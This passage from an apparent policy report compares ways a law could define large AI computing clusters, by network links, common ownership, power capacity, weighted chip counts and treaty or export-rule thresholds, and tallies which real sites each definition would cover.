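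Low-communication training weakens the network test too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports growing doubt about restrictions on networking, since developers can now distribute large-scale training with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between sites. Lowering the speed threshold to match would not help much, because at 1 Gbit/s, for example, the test would include almost any pair of data centers, whatever their use. The legal definition would need to depend on who controls the sites or which model they are training.

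### Adding up by owner or by training run

A rule based on common control would add up all the computing capacity that one company controls. The total would stay the same if the company moved chips between sites or changed the network, but it would measure the size of the company rather than of any cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* collects public estimates that Meta had 350,000 H100s at the end of 2024, Microsoft at least 475,000 and Apple 180,000. All three would exceed 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, which takes about 101,000 H100s, even if they had spread the chips among hundreds of small sites serving customers.

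A narrower version would combine only sites under common control that could train a single model together. Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta data centers would count as one cluster, but an isolated server room would not be included. This resembles the definition without a distance limit that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found impractical. That paper had to rely on public information, but a regulator could require owners to disclose their network connections and what they use them for. "Control" would need to include long leases as well as ownership, because a developer that rents several campuses can use them together just as well as an owner can. An ownership or licensing statute would also need explicit rules against splitting.

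A rule based on training runs would add up the operations used to train one model, wherever the chips were and whoever owned them. The 2024 proposal in the Federal Register included such a rule, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, alongside its cluster definition. A run shared between Wisconsin and Atlanta would have counted as one run whether or not the sites formed one cluster. The proposal's definition of training included later stages such as reinforcement learning, but it didn't specify whether successive stages of one model's training counted as a single run.

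This rule follows the model most closely, but it doesn't identify a site that a government could license or own. A data center may have no training runs planned when its owner applies for a building permit, and it may later host dozens of them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* also warns that a developer could split a run among several cloud companies, none of which would know its full size. Detecting this would require the companies to identify their customers and share information with one another.

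*Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes two often-confused kinds of training. In "distributed" training, one organization coordinates several distant sites, as Microsoft plans to do. In "decentralised" training, many contributors supply the chips without central coordination. A rule based on common control suits distributed training, because there is a company to license and a person who can order every site to stop. The rule would not count the hardware behind Covenant-72B as a single cluster, because the model had dozens of contributors. A fully decentralized run might also have no operator for a government to order to shut it down, although no training system was that decentralized when the paper appeared in 2025.

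This gap matters less for a law that covers only the largest sites than for one meant to cover every capable model. Twenty of Covenant-72B's eight-chip servers would have well under 1% of the capacity in the order's threshold. Epoch AI concludes that, because models can be trained over the internet, regulation that relies on large data centers can't effectively cover models below a certain size.

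## Electric power as the measure of size

A law could measure a site in megawatts (MW) instead of operations per second. One megawatt is a million watts, and 100 MW can supply about 80,000 US households, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. Pilz and Heim consider power capacity one of the most useful proxies for a data center's computing capacity. Some governments already use power thresholds for data centers, mostly to manage electricity grids or speed up construction.

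### Four meanings of a site's power

*IT power* is the most power the servers, switches and storage can draw at once. *Facility power* adds cooling, lighting and the losses from converting electricity to the voltages computers need. *Contracted grid capacity* is the most power a utility has agreed to deliver. *Actual draw* is the power the site uses, measured at one moment or averaged over a year.

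Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, a site needs 20% more electricity than its computers do. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) cites International Energy Agency averages of 1.41 worldwide, 1.14 for the largest cloud companies and 1.92 for other businesses' own data centers. It calculates that a cluster of 1,024 H100s with 1.31 MW of IT power would need 1.57 MW in an efficient new building, but 2.35 MW in an ordinary company's data center in a hot climate.

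These ratios normally describe a whole year's consumption. A legal threshold is more likely to apply to maximum power use, and cooling systems use the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of AI sites uses a "peak PUE", the ratio of a site's total power capacity to the power capacity of its computing equipment. Its default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

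### Converting the order's threshold

NVIDIA rates a DGX H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for eight chips, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself uses up to 0.7 kilowatts of that, and the rest goes to the server's other parts, such as conventional processors, fans and network cards. At 16-bit precision, the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s, so the servers need

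101,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 129 MW.

Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers. The table gives the same cluster's size under other measures. The last row assumes that a site uses 75% of its capacity on average, as *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) does.

| What the law counts | Size of the cluster |
|---|---|
| AI servers only | 129 MW |
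| All IT equipment | 147 MW |
| Facility power, peak PUE of 1.2 | 176 MW |
| Facility power, peak PUE of 1.4 | 206 MW |
| Average draw of the whole facility | 132 to 154 MW |

A threshold of 150 MW would cover this cluster if the law measured facility power, but not if it measured IT power. If the law measured average draw, the result would depend on the cooling system. Contracted grid capacity could be almost any number, because an owner who plans to expand may reserve 400 MW years before using it, while one with gas turbines on site may contract for only 50 MW.

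Even a single server has more than one power rating. The DGX H100 has six power supplies of 3.3 kilowatts each, some of them spares, for a total of 19.8 kilowatts. An inspector who added the power supply ratings would conclude that the cluster needed 250 megawatts.

IT power tracks computing capacity most closely. If the threshold used facility power, an owner could reduce a site's figure from 206 MW to 176 MW by installing better cooling, without removing a chip. A threshold based on actual draw would be even easier to avoid, because the owner could run the chips slowly during an inspection. The best legal measure is therefore the maximum IT power of the installed equipment. However, utilities meter the whole site, so a regulator using their records would have to estimate IT power. Assuming a PUE of 1.2 when the true figure is 1.4 would make the estimate about 17% too high.

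### How much computing a megawatt buys in 2026

NVIDIA says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 of its Rubin accelerators, the generation that went into full production in 2026. Without sparsity, their combined peak is 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, 7 × 10^20 at 8 bits and 1.4 × 10^21 at 4 bits. A site with these chips needs much less power to reach the order's threshold.

| Precision | H100 servers | Rubin site |
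|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 129 MW | 62.5 MW |
| 8-bit | 64 MW | 14 MW |
| 4-bit | Not supported | 7 MW |

Nvidia doesn't specify whether its 100 MW means IT power or facility power. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, from the server maker 2CRSi, puts a rack of 72 Rubin chips at roughly 190 to 230 kW. At that rate, the racks for 40,000 chips would need 106 to 128 MW by themselves, so Nvidia may be assuming that they run below maximum power. At maximum power, the figures in the right-hand column would be about 6% to 28% higher.

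Even so, an owner who replaced 129 MW of H100 servers with Rubin racks would get up to twice the computing capacity at 16 bits and up to four and a half times as much at 8 bits, without changing the site's size in megawatts.

Chips made at about the same time also differ in how much computing they do per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Huawei's Horinger site at 170 MW, with the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. By Nvidia's figures, a site with its newer Rubin chips would reach that capacity with 23 MW. A 100 MW threshold would therefore cover the Huawei site but miss an equally capable Rubin site.

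### Power thresholds already in law

President Trump's *Executive Order 14318* (July 2025) defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of "new load" dedicated to AI. Other rules set lower thresholds and apply them to different quantities.

| Rule | Threshold | What it counts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive (2023) | 500 kilowatts | Installed IT power | Annual publication of energy and water use |
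| Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) | 75 MW, or less if the state's utility commission decides | Total load at one site, for a new or expanded grid connection | Protecting the grid and its other customers |
| Executive Order 14318 (2025) | Over 100 MW | New load dedicated to AI | Faster permits, federal finance and federal land |

None of these rules is designed to identify who could train a powerful model. The American order offers benefits to companies above its threshold, including loans, grants, tax incentives and quicker environmental reviews. A company therefore has a reason to exaggerate its plans, whereas under a licensing law it would have a reason to understate them.

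The wording of Executive Order 14318 would work badly in a licensing law. It doesn't specify whether "load" means IT power or facility power, or whether a "facility" is one building or a campus. Because it counts only new load, an owner could add 90 MW to a 500 MW site without meeting the definition, then do the same a year later. The Texas law avoids this problem by counting the total load at the site after the expansion. It also requires customers to disclose similar requests for grid capacity elsewhere in the state, because developers often apply for the same project in several places and build only one. A regulator who counted every request as a planned computing site would therefore overcount.

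Executive Order 14318 also revoked the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), which had defined large sites without using megawatts. President Biden signed that order in January 2025 to help companies build "frontier AI data centers" on federal land. It defined these as data centers that could be used to develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model roughly equal to or better than the state of the art. This definition is based directly on training ability and still applies as hardware improves. But experts could disagree about what time frame is reasonable, and an owner can't know what the state of the art will be when the building opens. The 100 MW test is cruder, but an applicant can use an engineering plan to show that a site meets it.

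### What outsiders can see

Records of a site's planned power supply exist before it has any chips, because the owner must apply for a grid connection, often years in advance. In the United States, data centers normally also need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the permit documents often list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Epoch AI uses these permits to estimate a site's peak power, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than they would need to run at full power.

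Once construction starts, satellite images show three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and estimates the capacity of each from details such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

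IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

Other estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Estimates from six sources for the facility power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 MW. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. A regulator could use such estimates to decide which sites to inspect, but an owner whose site was estimated to be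 10% above a legal threshold could reasonably dispute the figure.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its public catalog covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The catalog concentrates on large sites, and Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW are harder to find and could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

### How small a site can satellites find?

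*How to Catch a GPU* puts the practical lower limit for satellite detection at about 10 MW, which it equates with 10,000 H100s. Cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. The computers could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A small building with a large array of cooling towers therefore stands out.

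A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 100 kW data center fits inside a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from one project, a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample apparently had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be lower. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods.

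Utility records can help a regulator find data centers, which use a large and nearly constant amount of electricity. So do aluminum smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, some as large as 500 MW. The records therefore give the regulator a list of possible data centers to compare with satellite images.

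Detecting a site is harder if its owner is trying to hide it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw.

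These limits depend on heat, so a hidden site can hold more computing capacity as chips become more efficient. By Nvidia's figures, 10 MW now supports 4,000 Rubin accelerators. Their peak capacity equals that of about 16,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 35,000 at 8-bit precision.

### A registry of sites above 1 MW

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a much lower threshold for a central registry. It mainly proposes that owners register their AI chips. It also proposes a second registry for data centers that have no AI chips but could hold them later, and suggests including any site that currently uses more than 1 MW, enough for about 1,000 H100s (or closer to 800, based on the DGX H100's power rating). It estimates that a government with strong political support could set up such a registry in less than a year.

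The registry would cover thousands to tens of thousands of sites worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the number between roughly 1,325 and 30,000. The range is wide because the survey behind both estimates counted data centers above 0.1 MW and above 10 MW, but not above 1 MW. US data give a firmer minimum. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* found a median capacity of 4.5 MW among 2,132 data centers, so more than 1,000 in the US alone exceed 1 MW.

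Most of these sites would have little to do with AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that uses other than AI accounted for over 80% of data centers' electricity. It still favors a low threshold because a government that wanted to break a treaty could divide a training run among many small sites. For example, 100,000 H100s could be split among twenty data centers with 5,000 chips each, and each site would need only about 6 MW.

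A law about the largest sites does not require most of this information. One megawatt of H100 servers, running at 16-bit precision, provides less than 1% of the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A threshold of 100 MW would have covered an estimated 110 to 225 data centers in 2023, according to Pilz and Heim. That number is probably rising quickly. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026, although developers may not build them all.

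### What megawatts leave out

Power shows how much equipment a site can run but not what the equipment is. A 150 MW building may contain AI chips, ordinary cloud servers or cryptocurrency machines, and several tenants may share it. Inspectors could narrow the possibilities by comparing the owner's declared hardware with the site's electricity use. If an owner declared 50,000 H100s, for example, the servers should need at most about 64 MW. If the site drew 120 MW, the owner would have to explain the difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that this method works poorly when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers.

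Analysts also can't always estimate a data center's power from its visible cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centers, for example, have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Analysts can still recognize these buildings from earlier examples. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

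On-site generation creates a different gap, because electricity that never crosses the grid does not appear in a utility's records. *How to Catch a GPU* considers this a fairly simple way to hide a site's consumption at any scale, and warns that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power could make on-site generation normal. A domestic law can close most of this gap by counting all the power the equipment can use, whatever its source. Gas turbines also need air quality permits in the United States and are visible in satellite images. These measures are less useful against a foreign government that wants to hide a site. It could, for instance, use a naval reactor, some of which can produce more than 100 MW of electricity.

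A power threshold also needs a rule about which buildings to add together. For its catalog, Epoch AI combines nearby buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, that share a hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not a network connects them. That is reasonable for estimating the size of a site, but it could combine two buildings whose chips have never worked on the same task. Power capacity doesn't measure how chips are networked, so a law that depends on whether they can train one model together still needs a separate test.

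The most serious difficulty with a power threshold is that efficiency keeps improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites estimates that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, and that better training methods each year cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third. At that rate of chip improvement, the computing capacity that fits under a fixed power threshold grows tenfold in five years. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a model of given ability in a given time would fall by almost 80% each year. A training run that first needed 129 MW would need less than 6 MW two years later, which is below the proven range of satellite detection.

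A power threshold is therefore a poor way to define a fixed level of danger. It works better in a law about the largest sites, because frontier companies tend to use more efficient chips to do more computing rather than to save electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that the largest data centers will continue to need large amounts of power. It presents tracking chips as the better approach for international agreements, but says that focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where owners are less likely to build secret sites.

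### Power as a first screen

Many of these objections are weaker if power only determines which sites a regulator examines more closely. A site above the power threshold would have to disclose its hardware, and the legal consequences would depend on that hardware. A cryptocurrency mine might then have to complete a form, but it would not need an AI license.

A power screen must be low enough to include every site of interest, so the regulator must base it on the most efficient chips available. Using Nvidia's figures for Rubin, the screen would need to start at about 14 MW to include every site that could reach 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide had more than 10 MW, so most of the sites included would probably be irrelevant. For a threshold of 10^22, the screen could start at about 1,400 MW, which would exclude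 nearly all ordinary data centers. The regulator would have to lower either figure whenever a more efficient chip came into use.

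## The number of chips as the measure of size

A law could also set its threshold as a number of accelerators. Owners know how many they have bought, and an inspector can count them. The law could count each physical chip as one, or it could weight chips by their computing speed or their memory.

### Counting physical chips

Manufacturers don't always count chips the same way. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack contains 36 of what Nvidia calls superchips. Each superchip holds two accelerators, and each accelerator is a package containing two large pieces of silicon. The rack therefore has 36, 72 or 144 chips, depending on the definition. In 2025 Nvidia announced a rack for its Rubin generation as the NVL144, counting pieces of silicon, but later renamed it the NVL72, counting packages.

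Even with an agreed definition of a chip, the number of chips is an unreliable measure of computing capacity because chips differ greatly in speed. Reaching Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision takes about 320,000 A100s, 101,000 H100s, 40,000 GB300 accelerators or 25,000 Rubins. A limit of 100,000 chips would therefore allow an owner of Rubins about 13 times as much computing capacity as an owner of A100s. It would also give manufacturers a reason to put more silicon in each package.

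In 2026, US officials considered limiting the number of chips that each Chinese buyer could purchase. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reports that AMD's MI325 chips would also have counted toward the cap. The MI325X performs about a third more 16-bit operations per second than the H200. If each had counted as one chip, a buyer could have obtained about a third more computing capacity under the same cap by choosing AMD.

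### Weighting chips by speed or memory

An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the same capacity as one H100. To convert a chip by speed, the owner divides its peak operations per second by the H100's. A GB300 accelerator, at 2,500 trillion operations per second, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. This only restates operations per second in a more familiar unit, so the result still depends on numerical precision. A Rubin accelerator counts as 4 H100-equivalents at 16 bits but almost 9 at 8 bits.

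To convert by memory, the owner divides a chip's memory by the H100's 80 GB. Memory matters because the chips have to hold the whole model while they train it. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, to store the parameter, its gradient and several numbers used to set the size of its next update. A model with 80 billion parameters takes up 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s.

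The two conversions can give very different results. The figures below use manufacturers' ratings, with speed measured at 16 bits.

| Accelerator | H100-equivalents by speed | H100-equivalents by memory |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H100 NVL | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | about 3.5 |
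| Nvidia Rubin | 4.0 | 3.6 |

A law that counted only speed would treat an H200 and an H100 as equal, although the H200 can hold a much larger model. Counting only memory would put an A100 level with an H100, which is three times as fast.

US trade law already combines a speed test with a memory test, but the memory test uses bandwidth rather than size. A tariff introduced in January 2026 applies to chips within certain ranges of memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure that weights operations by their bit length. According to the law firm Pillsbury, one pair of ranges is a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The White House gave the H200 and MI325X as examples of covered chips. Such narrow ranges work for a tariff on a few known products, but a cluster law would need minimums that also cover future chips.

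### The "covered chip cluster"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025 and later revised it. The treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory.

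| Measure | One H100 | Treaty's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 15,824 trillion |
| TPP | 15,824 | 253,184 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 1,280 GB |

The number 15,824 appears twice because TPP multiplies the H100's speed by 16 bits, while the limit multiplies it by 16 chips.

Hardware needs to exceed only one of these limits to count. Seventeen H100s qualify, and so do smaller numbers of chips with more memory, such as 14 of the NVL version, ten H200s or five GB300 accelerators. Seventeen A100s also qualify by memory, although together they are only about as fast as five H100s. A pod of 32 TPU v6e chips, which the treaty gives as an example of a covered cluster, exceeds the speed limit but has only 1,024 GB of memory.

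MIRI considers operations per second more important than memory, but added the memory limit to prevent people from secretly training a model across many small groups of chips. In methods such as DiLoCo, which exchange data only occasionally, each group normally holds a complete copy of the model. A group with less than 1,280 GB of memory would struggle to train a model much larger than 80 billion parameters this way, unless it kept some of the data in slower memory outside the accelerators. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run was expected to have eight B200s, which equal about 18 H100s by either measure and would have put it just above the treaty's limits.

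The treaty's definition of an H100-equivalent is ambiguous for newer chips. It gives the H100's 16-bit speed "or" its TPP, without specifying which precision to use when a chip's TPP varies with precision. By Nvidia's figures, it takes four Rubins to exceed the limit at 16 bits, but only two if the owner calculates TPP at 8 bits. MIRI wanted a limit that ordinary people would rarely reach, and noted that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but two Rubins would fit in one small server.

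### How location enters the treaty's definition

A cluster had to pass every test in Executive Order 14110, but under the treaty, chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically co-located.
- The connections between separate machines have a combined bandwidth of more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

Three servers with eight H100s each would count if they were in the same building, even with no cable between them. Two groups of nine H100s in different countries would count if they were training one model together, however slow the connection. An owner couldn't avoid the treaty's bandwidth condition by splitting one fast port into several slow ones, because the condition applies to their combined speed. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers.

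The first condition could count hardware with different owners as one cluster. If three companies each kept one eight-chip server in a shared data center, the servers would together form a covered cluster that no single company owned. This matters less in a treaty, because each government must ensure that all such clusters in its territory are in declared facilities. A licensing law would have to specify which of the three companies needed the license.

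Another difficulty is that the phrase "any set of AI chips", read literally, includes 17 unconnected H100s in 17 cities, which would make the three conditions pointless. MIRI apparently didn't intend this, because another article allows small groups of chips to remain outside monitored facilities if nobody gathers or networks them into a covered cluster. That article also forbids moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring, or breaking up an existing cluster to escape the definition.

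### Why the treaty's limit is so low

Sixteen H100s have a capacity of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, roughly 1/6,300 of the order's threshold of 10^20. The treaty's limit is lower because it is meant to prevent training, not just to identify the largest sites.

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, working at 8 bits and half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored group of chips that size could therefore train a small model, but a prohibited run would be impractical. If the treaty used the order's threshold instead, a site just below it, with 101,000 H100s, could complete a prohibited run in under three hours at the same precision and efficiency, before inspectors arrived.

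The limit also has to make it difficult to split work among several groups of chips. To finish 10^24 operations in three months instead of two years, a violator would need eight groups of 16 H100s, or 128 chips. That is still a small number, so the treaty also covers chips that are networked to work together.

A government that wanted to own or license only the largest sites would have no reason to monitor groups of 16 H100s. A limit that low would cover many offices and laboratories, and the government would learn little from it about who owned the largest clusters. Even a university training a model on 500 chips would not defeat the law's purpose. Baker and colleagues take an intermediate position, focusing on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They argue that governments can oversee advanced AI at this scale without intruding on smaller projects.

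MIRI acknowledges that its limit would be hard to enforce. It is unsure how easily governments could find data centers with 1,000 chips, and thinks groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Even so, it suggests that governments might later have to lower the limit to 8 H100-equivalents.

Better training methods add to the pressure to lower the limit. If they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three to stay equally strict. The treaty also restricts AI research, because otherwise governments might eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers.

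### Chip quantities in US export rules

In January 2025, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have limited how much AI computing capacity most countries could buy. BIS set the limits in TPP, but most of them convert almost exactly to round numbers of H100s. BIS probably started from chip counts and converted them to TPP so that the limits would also apply to other chips.

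The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, limited most countries to a total of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A country could get up to twice as much if its government gave the United States certain assurances. Companies with special approval had a separate limit for each country where they operated, which rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion (about 320,000) in 2027.

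Companies based in the United States or 18 close partner countries could apply for a different approval that set limits as percentages. Approved companies could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing capacity outside these countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. The amount allowed would have grown with a company's total capacity, whereas a fixed limit on the number of chips becomes more restrictive as clusters grow.

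None of these limits defined a cluster, since a country could have put its 50,000 H100s in one building or spread them among hundreds of offices. SIA (2025), a trade association for US chip makers, complained that the quotas applied "regardless of use case or cluster size". That description is fair, because a limit on national capacity can't be used to tell whether a particular site is large enough to need a license.

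BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would not, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the regulations. In early March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring US permission for nearly all exports of AI accelerators.

The draft's requirements depended on the size of the purchase. An analysis by Fudan University puts the lowest tier at fewer than 1,000 GB300 accelerators, or other chips with the same computing capacity. Alper and Nellis report for Reuters that an exemption from the full requirements would depend on the exporter monitoring the chips and the buyer using software that prevented them from being linked to other chips to form a cluster. Foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government,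 and installations of up to 200,000 could require visits from US officials.

The software condition addresses a gap in any purchase limit, because several buyers could each stay below it and then connect their chips. But software is easier to alter than a restriction built into the hardware. The government never tested this approach. It withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

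### The rule now in force

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the regulation that removed most of the Diffusion Rule, also introduced a quantity limit. Under the new rule, a company needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will rent out more than 12 million TPP of computing capacity to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. BIS had held since 2009 that selling remote access to computers was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

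That limit equals about 760 H100s, or 200 GB300 accelerators if the exporter uses their 4-bit speed, which gives the highest TPP. Three racks of GB300s would exceed it. The rule counts only the capacity provided to the restricted companies, so a site with 100,000 chips and no such customers would be outside it, even though a much smaller site could need a license.

The limit applies to one data center or to several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition doesn't specify a distance or a connection speed. But ordinary cloud companies also copy data and move work between sites, so the definition could combine data centers that have never been used together to train a model.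 Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might add them together, and considers the method of aggregation a key subject for public comments.

### Chip numbers in the EU's gigafactory plans

The European Union uses a chip count as a target rather than a limit. In February 2025, the European Commission announced plans to help finance "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as in the AI computing centers it was already setting up.

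A site with 100,000 H100s would fall just short of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, while one with the same number of GB300 accelerators would have two and a half times that capacity. This uncertainty is tolerable in an announcement, because officials can compare the actual designs before they award any money, but in a licensing law it could determine whether a site was covered.

The limits in these rules and plans range from 16 to 320,000 H100s. The conversions below use TPP for limits stated in TPP and 16-bit speed for the others.

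| Rule or plan | Quantity | Approximate number of H100s | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | One cluster |
| US rule of November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 760 | Capacity provided to restricted companies |
| US draft of March 2026, lowest tier | 1,000 GB300s | 2,500 | One purchase or installation |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country limit | 790 million TPP | 50,000 | Chips licensed for one country |
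| US cap considered in March 2026 | 75,000 H200s | 75,000 | One Chinese company's purchases |
| EU gigafactory | 100,000 chips | 100,000 to 250,000 | One planned site |
| AI Diffusion Rule, company limit for 2027 | 5.064 billion TPP | 320,000 | One approved company's chips in one country |

Only the treaty and the EU plan describe a single cluster or site. The November 2026 rule comes close, but its limit depends on the customers.

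### Registering and tracing chips

Chips are easier to trace than computing capacity. They are physical objects, often with serial numbers, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Under the approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, officials would first locate the chips using owners' reports, inspections or factory records. They could then use security cameras to check that none were removed.

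The timed signals that Chaudhry suggested might instead verify the location of newer chips. Each chip would sign its response with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so this method requires better security than an ordinary inventory does.

MIRI's treaty would give governments 120 days to submit a register of all covered clusters. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Officials would also track new chips from the factory until installation. For small sales, the treaty would require only "reasonable efforts" to notice if someone is assembling a covered cluster from separate purchases.

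A law about the largest sites could use a much simpler register. A cluster of 101,000 H100s fills about 12,600 eight-chip servers. The regulator could compare the owner's declaration with the manufacturer's sales records, then count the racks and open a sample of the servers. Sales records alone would not be enough, because the buyer may have resold the chips or split them among several sites.

The law would also have to specify how to count chips that are broken, idle or in storage. Under the Diffusion Rule, an approved company's chips stopped counting toward its limit once they failed or the company lost, resold or moved them, although it had to report these changes twice a year. MIRI's treaty, by contrast, counts broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, so an owner can't declare good chips faulty to make room for more.

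Whether the law counts spare chips matters for sites close to the threshold. An owner with 98,000 H100s in use and 4,000 spares would be above the order's threshold if every chip on the site counted, but below it if only those in use did. Hardware in a cluster of this size fails several times an hour, so the number of working chips would also change constantly. A licensing law should therefore count every chip on the site, including spares, until the owner documents its removal or destruction.

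A weighted count also needs a list of how many H100-equivalents each type of chip represents, and someone must update it when new chips appear. With a formula such as TPP, regulators can instead rate a new chip as soon as its manufacturer publishes its speed. But the formula doesn't account for memory, which would need a separate test.

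## Which real sites each definition catches

Epoch AI's public data make it possible to test these definitions on real sites. Most of the figures are estimates, and Epoch AI counts only AI chips toward a site's computing capacity.

### How many sites pass each line

These totals come from counting entries in two Epoch AI tables, since Epoch AI does not publish totals for these thresholds. The June 2026 table gives each site's capacity in H100-equivalents, rated at 8 bits, and the September table gives each site's IT power.

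| Line | Tracked sites at or above it in 2026 | In October 2023, when President Biden signed the order |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits | 34 (June 11) | At most 1 |
| 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits | 25 (June 11) | 0 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 25 (June 11) | 0 |
| 100 MW of IT power | 46 (September 4) | 0 |
| 1 GW (1,000 MW) of IT power | 0 (September 4), 2 in the latest estimates | 0 |

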